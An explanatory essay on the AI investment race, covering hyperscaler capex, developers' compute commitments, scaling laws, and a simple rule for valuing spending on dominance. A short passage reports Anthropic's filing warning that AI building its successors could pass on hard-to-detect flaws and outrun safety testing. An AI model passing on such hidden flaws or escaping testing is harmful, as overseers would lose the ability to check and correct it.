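# The AI investment race: why companies spend for future dominance, and whether they know where it leads

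## The companies, the technology they are buying, and the basic terms

The AI investment race is a contest among a small number of companies, most of them American, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and the data centres it runs on. Together they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They do so partly because they believe that whoever leads in the technology will hold a position that rivals cannot win back, and partly because customers already pay for AI services, in amounts that have grown very fast. Governments that want to stay ahead of other countries also encourage the spending, as do investors who fear missing a boom, so the motives are hard to separate.

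### Who takes part

Frontier developers train the most capable general models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX) are the other large American developers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong models that anyone can download.

Hyperscalers run very large data centres and rent out the capacity or use it themselves. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their spending on buildings and chips is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. A company charges this cost against profit over several years instead of all at once. Much of the money goes to chip makers. Nvidia designs the best-known AI processors, AMD sells competing ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for both. Google and Amazon also design their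 own chips.

Google is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. It trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, and its highly profitable advertising business helps pay for them. According to Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, such a company, unlike a newcomer, can reserve scarce processors for itself, spread fixed costs over many services, and put its model into software that people already use. OpenAI and Anthropic started with none of these advantages, so they need outside data centres and funding, and they often get both from the same source.

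Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing through 2036. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, for a fee, and builds models that compete with it. These details appear in the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, has promised $20 billion more, and will receive at least $114.5 billion from Anthropic through 2033. Microsoft will receive at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic and also sells Claude, but its older and larger stake is in OpenAI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI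 at about $13 billion.

Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models, and a compute commitment is a promise to buy it in future years, often with payment due whether or not the buyer uses it. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half of the spending due through 2030. Some of that money goes to a direct competitor, SpaceX's AI business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for the use of Nvidia chips, over terms that run into 2029.

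The chip makers have also become shareholders. Seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside its listing that November: $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, and smaller sums from Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Google's purchase was part of an investment it had already promised, so not all of the money was new. The shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters for a company the founders own. The suppliers therefore can't outvote the founders, but they control the chips and much of the sales channel.

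Lenders, as well as investors, fund the spending. In one arrangement, a company set up solely for the deal borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion.

Critics call these arrangements circular because the same companies invest cash in Anthropic and get it back as computing fees. They are partly right, since orders from a customer that Amazon funds are weaker evidence of demand than orders from one it doesn't. But Anthropic also earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the buyers are mostly outside businesses paying through existing cloud accounts.

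AI companies often quote their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reported that the company's actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion. Both figures can be correct, because the run rate equals a year's revenue only if customers keep paying at October's pace for twelve months.

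### Training a model and running it

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, the developer shows it a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with a checkable result. Running the model, called inference, means using it with its parameters fixed to produce text for users, one token at a time.

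Training a model and running it both take compute, and the amounts are easy to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token that a model processes. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24, operations. Running it takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so training takes as much compute as serving six trillion tokens to users, or six billion requests of a thousand tokens each.

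This is only approximate, because many newer models use a fraction of their parameters for any one token (37 billion out of 671 billion in DeepSeek's V3, according to Grogan), which makes them cheaper to train and run. But models that reason step by step produce a lot of text before they answer, so each request costs more.

A developer pays to train a model before it knows what the model will be worth, while the costs of running the model come with customers and income. Yet a data centre can often do both jobs. In its presentation to investors, Anthropic described a single pool of chips that it can use for research, building new models or serving customers as needed, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). An outsider who sees a company order more chips therefore can't tell whether it is investing in the next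 model or serving users of the current one.

### Why developers think money buys capability

Developers spend this much on training because they expect larger training runs to produce better models, without the results depending mainly on clever design or luck. Their confidence goes back to the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured in 2020. They trained language models ranging from as few as 768 parameters to as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and tested each on text it had not seen. They scored each model by its loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next.

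The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

L = aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used for training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. For training runs that divide their compute well between model size and data, b was about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Suppose the loss starts at 3 in the paper's units, which means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. After the tenfold increase in compute, the loss is 2.67 and the probability is about 7%.

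The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million.

This looks like a terrible deal, but the curve's regularity attracted developers. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the design of the model barely affected it. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss hardly changed. A company could train some small models, fit the curve and estimate how a much larger one would score before paying for it, which is rarely possible in research.

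The scaling law has limits. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten eventually, since the loss can't reach zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts that later researchers added a constant to the formula to get a better fit. The constant acts as a floor, and the percentage cut applies only to the part of the loss above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experimental settings. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra compute for bigger models, but later work led developers towards much more data, about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula also covers only prediction error, which is different from useful ability.

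Companies can also use compute to improve a model after its initial training. Grogan, who argues that returns on bigger initial training runs have declined, points out that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, and got its gains from further training. This is evidence against simply making each model larger, but weaker evidence against buying compute, because further training and step-by-step reasoning also use a lot of it.

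The formula alone can't justify the spending. Paying ten times as much for an 11% improvement makes sense if the improvement opens up uses that customers will pay for, or if, as in a race, being slightly ahead of everyone else is worth a great deal.

### From research laboratories to a race

The two laboratories that set the pattern, DeepMind and OpenAI, did not start as ordinary businesses. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit at the end of 2015, partly out of concern about how much of the field Google would control. OpenAI was still a non-profit in April 2018, when Clark (2018), its strategy and communications director, described it as one to a US congressional committee.

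OpenAI published its charter the same month. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI generally means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Many developers expect to get from AGI to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and thinks the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

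OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise was unusual, but it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and had good enough values. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence and expected to need substantial resources, and a laboratory that believes both things will try to stay ahead for as long as it distrusts the others.

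In 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" structure, which let it offer investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied supercomputing on its cloud, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to limit its own incentive to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. The scaling paper followed in January 2020. Dario Amodei, who had guided that research, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021.

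OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it was immediately popular. In less than a year, most of today's competitors and many of the ties between them were in place. Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February. Google announced its Bard chatbot the same month and merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in April. Meta released LLaMA, a model that outsiders could run on their own machines. Anthropic released Claude in March, Musk announced xAI in July, and Amazon committed its first $4 billion to Anthropic in September.

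OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings when it restructured as a for-profit company, Fortune (2026) reported. The edit alone proves little, because the new wording matches the mission sentence in the 2018 charter, which never included the word. The restructuring's main goal is more telling, since it was to attract more private investment, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (2026).

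Laboratories that feared a race ended up in one, funded by companies that also rent them computing power and compete with them. It is still unclear whether the spending now comes from the hope of a lasting lead, orders already in hand, national rivalry, or a boom that feeds on itself. The prize may not exist in the form the companies imagine, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called it unlikely that one winner would take the whole market. It is also unclear whether the developers know where this leads. In 2020 they had a formula for how fast prediction error would fall, but none for what a model with a given error would be able to do, or for what would happen to the companies and countries that built it.

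## How much is being spent, and by whom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capex in 2026, about three times what they spent in 2024. The table's figures are in billions of dollars, by calendar year. The last column is guidance, the forecasts the companies gave shareholders in October.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance |
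|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | 75.8 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 245 | about 410 | about 207 | 720–740 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' annual results. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its entries are the sum of the four quarters in each calendar year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted slightly more for the latest quarter, just over $210 billion, and calculated that this was 84% of the spending in all of 2024. That implies about $250 billion for 2024, close to the table's total. He also puts the four companies' capex over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, so they spent roughly a quarter of that in the first nine months of 2026.

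Spending forecasts rose through most of the year. Meta (2026) first expected to spend $115–135 billion, raised the range to $125–145 billion with its first-quarter results, and by October had lifted the bottom of the range to $135 billion. But Microsoft cut its forecast that month from $175 billion to $170 billion. According to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, the company blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late and said its plans had not changed.

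Amazon looks more likely to exceed its guidance of $220 billion than to meet it. It spent about $176 billion on property and equipment from January to September, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish tally of the four companies. To stop at $220 billion, it would have to cut quarterly spending from about $76 billion to less than $50 billion, just as its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was promising to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. By Fitzgerald's calculation, Alphabet must instead raise its spending from $51 billion to at least $63 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of its guidance range.

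### Why the published totals differ

Press totals for 2026 range from about $650 billion to $740 billion, mostly because they were written at different times. In January, guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, plus Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, came to between $630 billion and $660 billion. The $740 billion figure is the top of October's range, which the Financial Times used, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Some lists also mix company guidance with outside estimates. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts Meta at about $150 billion, above the top of Meta's own range.

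Leases account for some of the rest. A finance lease is a long rental that accounting rules treat much like a purchase, and companies differ in whether they include it in capex. Microsoft's $45.2 billion for the latest quarter includes finance leases, and without them the figure is $39.4 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which raises Amazon's figure from $75.8 billion to $78.7 billion. That choice explains the whole gap between his quarterly total of $210 billion and the Financial Times' $207 billion.

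Mixing financial and calendar years causes a larger error. Microsoft spent about $145 billion in its financial year to June 2026. Adding that figure to the other companies' calendar-year guidance understates the total by about $25 billion.

Capex also leaves out some construction. Meta has a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners' share, about $33 billion, pays for data centres that Meta will use but is not counted in Meta's capex.

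### How much is for AI, and how much is dearer parts

None of the four companies publishes a figure for AI alone. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion in the latest quarter, about 65% of the company's total by Fitzgerald's count, but AWS buys ordinary servers as well as AI ones. Alphabet told shareholders that the vast majority of its capex went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. Meta's AI spending is hard to separate because the company also uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so the same server can support both its old business and its new one.

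The growth in spending gives a rough estimate of AI's share. If none of the $245 billion spent in 2024 was for AI, and the companies' other business still needs that much every year, then the remaining $485 billion of 2026 capex is for AI, about two thirds of the total. The true share is probably higher, perhaps three quarters or more, because a good part of the 2024 spending was already for AI. Amazon (2026) supports the idea that AI explains most of the growth. It reports that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, primarily because of AI.

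But some of that growth reflects higher prices for parts, mainly memory chips, rather than more equipment. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said about 75% of capex in the latest quarter went on short-lived assets, mostly processors, and that this included higher memory and storage costs. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce also gives more expensive components as one reason it expects server spending to keep rising. Neither Hood nor TrendForce says how many dollars the higher prices added.

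Bank of America's breakdown of data centre costs gives some idea of how much of the companies' capex could reflect higher server prices. CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026) reported the bank's estimate of $49 million per megawatt of capacity, of which servers account for $31.4 million, or 64%. At that share, servers would make up about $467 billion of the four companies' $730 billion in planned capex. If more expensive parts had raised server prices by 10%, about $42 billion of the server spending would be due to the price increase, equal to 13% of the rise in capex since 2025. With a 30% increase, it would be about $108 billion, or a third of the rise. The 10% and 30% increases are illustrative, and the calculation somewhat overstates the effect because not all capex goes into data centres.

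Even if the larger figure is right, more equipment would still explain most of the rise, and the companies are installing a lot of it. Microsoft added 24 data centres in the quarter. Jassy said Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year.

### Forecasts for 2027

Amazon and Alphabet have said only that they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Meta was still working on its budget in October. The published totals for 2027 are therefore outsiders' forecasts. LaC News24 reported one from Bank of America, and NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026) reported one from ICICI Bank in India. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* includes TrendForce's forecast, and Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) includes one from the rating agency S&P Global.

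| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | about $1 trillion |
| ICICI Bank | The same four and Oracle | $1.069 trillion |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers | up to $1.163 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Report on the four, Oracle and SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | The four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | over $1.5 trillion |

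Part of the gap between the forecasts arises because the larger totals cover more companies, but the forecasts also differ on growth. ICICI Bank expects the five companies it covers to spend 47% more than in 2026, while TrendForce expects a 60% rise for its nine, up from its earlier forecast of 50%.

Bank of America's 2027 forecast of $1.163 trillion deserves some suspicion. In August the bank expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend more than $860 billion in 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026). After nine months they had spent about $515 billion, so they would need to spend another $345 billion in the last quarter, and the most they have ever spent in a quarter is $210 billion. The bank has since lowered its 2027 forecast only slightly, from about $1.2 trillion. If the forecast covers the same four companies, their spending would have to rise 59% from their actual guidance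 for 2026. That is possible, since their spending is on course to rise about 78% in 2026, but it is a larger rise than the bank's August forecasts implied.

SpaceX plans to add $88.1 billion of spending in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua. It may not reach the 2027 figure, because tripling a construction programme in a year is difficult even with the money in hand. Oracle, which also rents out data centres, expects its capex to peak in this financial year and the next. ICICI Bank expects the whole group's capex to level off, reaching $1.184 trillion in 2028 and $1.213 trillion in 2030.

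### What the developers have promised to buy

OpenAI and Anthropic own few data centres, so most of their spending appears as compute commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period and describes planned spending rather than commitments, so only part of the difference is a cut. OpenAI has signed more deals since, including one with AWS.

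Anthropic's spending commitments have grown faster than any company's capex. Its draft prospectus in September put them at about $518 billion. By its November listing, the reported total was $900.9 billion, a rise of 74% in about two months. The half due by the end of 2030 works out at roughly $110 billion a year, which is still very large for a single customer. That annual figure is the one to compare with the hyperscalers' yearly capex.

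The hyperscalers have also made long-term spending commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments for equipment, capacity and energy, and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and similar obligations. Meta has committed to about $825 billion in future spending, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026).

OpenAI's $600 billion and the commitments of Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta can't meaningfully be added together. They cover different periods, and the total of about $3.4 trillion would count much of the same computing capacity more than once.

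Companies' commitments, capex and backlogs overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice. Meta's commitments include renting cloud capacity from other companies, and Amazon lists Meta among its new AWS customers. Amazon has to buy chips and build data centres to serve Meta, so the same capacity can appear in both Meta's commitments and Amazon's capex. Anthropic's commitment to rent chips from SpaceX overlaps with SpaceX's capex in the same way. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also appears in Microsoft's backlog, the $677 billion of business that customers have signed for and Microsoft has yet to deliver. Alphabet's $924 billion of commitments includes servers that will become capex when they are delivered, so adding its commitments to a forecast of its capex would count those servers twice.

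### Following one dollar

If Nvidia buys a dollar's worth of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic puts that dollar toward its computing bill from Microsoft, Microsoft records a dollar of revenue.

In the latest quarter, AWS made $17.8 billion of operating profit on $46.0 billion of sales, or 39 cents on the dollar. If Microsoft earns about the same on this contract, the other 61 cents cover electricity, staff and wear on the equipment. A customer as big as Anthropic probably pays less than average, which would reduce Microsoft's profit.

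Microsoft had to buy the equipment before it could rent it out. On Bank of America's estimates, each dollar it spends on a new data centre divides up like this:

- Servers take 64 cents. Much of this goes to Nvidia, which passes some of it on to TSMC and the memory makers.
- Networking equipment takes 10 cents.
- Other computing equipment takes about 4 cents.
- The remaining 22 cents pay for everything else, including power supply, backup generators and cooling.

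So some of the money Nvidia invests in Anthropic comes back to Nvidia as sales. The same dollar can be counted as funding for Anthropic, as part of a compute commitment, and as revenue for Microsoft. The equipment behind it is also counted as capital expenditure for Microsoft and revenue for Nvidia. Adding these up could make one dollar of outside money look like five dollars of AI spending.

Capex and compute commitments differ in size and timing. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a $60,000 server adds $60,000 to capex in the year of purchase but only $10,000 a year to the costs that rent must cover. Rent must also cover electricity, staff and profit, so a dollar of compute commitment supports less than a dollar of capex. This is one reason Anthropic's $900.9 billion can't be read as $900.9 billion of new data centres.

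Venture funding makes it even harder to tell who is spending what, because it can go both to companies that rent computers, such as Anthropic, and to the young data-centre companies that buy them. Large companies now do something similar with ordinary shares. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have offered to buy up to $5 billion of stock in Meta, a major buyer of chips. Even the full $5 billion is less than 4% of what Meta plans to spend in 2026.

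The safest approach is to count spending at one point in the chain. Capex is the best choice because it is closest to the physical chips and buildings. Its main weakness is coverage, since a total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta omits SpaceX, Oracle, the Chinese companies and the specialist firms that rent out AI chips. Bank of America puts all data-centre spending worldwide at $1 trillion in 2026, up from $275 billion in 2022.

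### Compared with the American economy

The four companies' planned capex for 2026 equals about 2.3% of US gross domestic product, which is about $32 trillion. The share was about 0.8% in 2024 and will be about 3.5% in 2027 if Bank of America's forecast is right.

During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, companies also built expensive networks ahead of expected demand. The American telecoms industry's capex peaked in 2000 at about $120 billion, or about 1.2% of GDP, which was then about $10.3 trillion. The four technology companies' capex passed that share of GDP in 2025 and is now nearly twice that share.

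The comparison is inexact because the technology companies build in many countries and not all of their capex is for AI. If AI accounts for three quarters of it, the 2026 share falls to about 1.7% of GDP, still well above the telecoms peak. But the telecoms figure covers an entire industry, while the modern one covers only four companies. Neither percentage measures how much the spending adds to US GDP, because a server imported from Taiwan counts as investment but is then subtracted as an import.

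The assets also differ in how long they last. Telecoms capex roughly halved within three years of its peak, but optical fibre laid during the boom stayed useful for decades. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the latest quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which have a useful life of six years, so most of that equipment will need replacing by about 2032.

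## How the hope of dominance justifies the spending

Servers that wear out in six years must either earn back their cost quickly or help their owner win something that outlasts them. The executives who order them have used both justifications. In public, they usually say that building too little is a worse mistake than building too much.

### What the executives have said

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence proves possible in three years and Meta has built on the assumption that it will take five, the company will be poorly placed for what he expects to be the most valuable technology in history. He accepted that the boom could end in a collapse, as earlier infrastructure booms had,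 but he considered Meta safer than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors to keep operating.

Building too early would waste only part of the money. On an earnings call the next month, Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare computers in its existing business, and at worst would slow new building for a while. Suppose Meta spends $200 billion two years too soon and leaves everything idle for those two years. If servers make up 64% of the cost, as in Bank of America's breakdown, and last six years, Meta loses a third of their working life, or about $43 billion, plus the cost of financing. It loses the full $200 billion only if it never finds a use for anything it built.

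Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had made a similar argument in July 2024, when he told analysts that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, and that Alphabet could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in the company. Alphabet was then spending about $13 billion a quarter. It now spends four times as much, and a surplus at that scale would be much harder to absorb. Pichai sounded more cautious in November 2025, when he told the BBC that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if it collapsed.

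Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to have gone further at a conference in June 2026. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* paraphrases him as suggesting that the developer with the most compute will win in the end, if models keep improving fast and the leading developers stay roughly level. That condition changes the claim's meaning, because if every leading developer has an equally good model, extra compute helps mainly by letting one of them serve more people.

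Brockman's quoted remarks are also about serving people. He said the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, and that only 10 or 20 million people were using agents (AI systems that carry out tasks themselves), compared with about a billion ChatGPT users. If all of them took up agents, OpenAI would have 50 to 100 times as many agent users to serve. This is a forecast, though, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

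### What Anthropic told investors about falling behind

Anthropic's prospectus gives a more specific reason to spend, which is that AI may soon speed up AI research. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic will lose to its rivals without this speedup, but news outlets quote milder language from the filing. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer limits.

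A warning of this kind is weak evidence of a business plan. In a prospectus, companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The milder statement shows that Anthropic worries about falling behind, but not that it thinks it must automate research to survive.

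The filing's amendments give more detail on how close Anthropic thinks it is. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then announced on 10 November that it had met it. The company based this decision on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

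A developer might pay a lot to be first because an early lead can grow. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same speed. If the leader then doubles its speed, it makes two years of progress in the next year while the follower makes one, and the gap grows from six months to eighteen. This assumes the follower cannot copy the leader or automate its own research, and Anthropic's determination rests on a forecast.

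### The spending rule

The executives' comparison amounts to a simple rule. Suppose a company is considering extra spending of C. Winning the race is worth V to it, and the extra spending would raise its chance of winning by d. On average, the spending brings in d × V, so the company should go ahead if:

d × V > C

A company gains as much by raising its chance of dominance from 5% to 7% as by raising it from 50% to 52%, because only the increase matters. Dividing C by V gives the smallest increase that justifies the spending. The table shows the result for $200 billion, roughly the sum that Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend.

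| Value of the prize | Added chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $500 billion | 40 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 20 points |
| $2 trillion | 10 points |
| $10 trillion | 2 points |
| $100 trillion | 0.2 points |

To be justified by a $10 trillion prize, the spending needs to add only two percentage points to the company's chance of winning, which sounds easy. With a $1 trillion prize it needs to add twenty, and few executives would claim that a single budget increase could do that. The two cases involve the same data centres and rivals, and differ only in how much the company thinks it would win.

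The prize is also the easiest number to inflate, because its estimated value has no ceiling. The added chance of winning can't exceed 100 percentage points, so no amount of optimism about it can justify spending $200 billion on a prize worth $150 billion. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic told investors that AI could have "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". This describes how much the technology might matter, which is different from how much profit one company could keep. Electricity transformed nearly every industry, but most of the benefit went to the people and businesses that used it.

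If investors pay 20 times a company's yearly profit for its shares, a $10 trillion prize is $500 billion of extra profit a year, nearly four times what Alphabet earned in 2025. A $1 trillion prize is $50 billion a year, somewhat less than Meta earned. Whether the spending is justified depends heavily on whether a lead can last, because paying 20 times yearly profit assumes that the profit will continue for a long time. If the winner made $500 billion a year for only three years before its rivals caught up, the prize would be worth $1.5 trillion at most, and the spending would have to raise the chance of winning by at least 13 percentage points to be justified.

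Waiting also reduces what the prize is worth today. For a company that wants a 10% annual return, $10 trillion received in ten years is worth about $3.9 trillion now. To justify the spending, the company would then need it to raise the chance of winning by about 5 percentage points instead of 2.

Nobody knows how to measure the added chance of winning either. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $1 trillion on compute and is considering another $200 billion, which would buy 20% more at the same prices. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, 20% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 0.9%. The law covers only initial training, and the money could also pay for experiments or more step-by-step reasoning, so the real benefit may be larger. But no formula converts a model's improvement into an added chance of winning. One executive could guess that the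 extra spending adds half a percentage point and another could guess five points, and neither could prove the other wrong. With a $10 trillion prize, half a point is worth $50 billion and five points $500 billion, so the first executive should not spend the $200 billion and the second should.

Very few people choose the numbers. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders will control a majority of votes on most matters at their company. The founders can also count benefits that never reach shareholders. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If its leaders believe the world is safer with Anthropic ahead, they can count that as part of the prize, and an outside investor has no way to price it.

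The rule also leaves out harm. Anthropic warned in the filing that a model that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test properly. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A full calculation would subtract the expected harm of such failures from the value of winning. Much of that harm would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own gains and losses will spend too much.

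### When the equipment pays for itself

The simple rule assumes that the equipment is worthless unless the company wins. In practice, a company that comes third can still rent out its data centres. Let R be what the new equipment would earn whoever wins, after running costs. The company then needs the race to justify only the part that R does not cover:

d × V > C − R

If $200 billion of equipment would earn $150 billion whether or not the company wins the race, the chance of winning has to justify only the remaining $50 billion. To do that, the equipment must raise the company's chance of winning by at least half a percentage point if the prize is worth $10 trillion, or five points if it is worth $1 trillion. If the equipment would earn $200 billion or more, the company should buy it even if there is no prize.

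Pichai's argument is mainly about R, because he expects Alphabet to find other uses for anything it overbuilds. Zuckerberg's argument is mainly about V. Brockman's remarks on demand are also about R, although his interviewer interpreted them as a theory of how to win.

### New markets, old businesses and waiting customers

A company may spend on AI to win a new market, to protect the business it already has, or to serve customers who are waiting for capacity. Most large spenders have all three motives, in different proportions.

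The hope of winning a new market is strongest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to fall back on. Zuckerberg's talk of superintelligence reflects the same hope at Meta. A company with this motive will build before it has customers and keep building for some time if revenue disappoints, because it is paying for a chance to win the market later.

Google is spending in large part to protect its old business. Its advertising income depends on people typing questions into a search engine, and a person who asks ChatGPT instead may never see a Google advertisement. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to depend on a rival for AI. Meta already reaches its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control, and he has complained for years about the limits this puts on its products.

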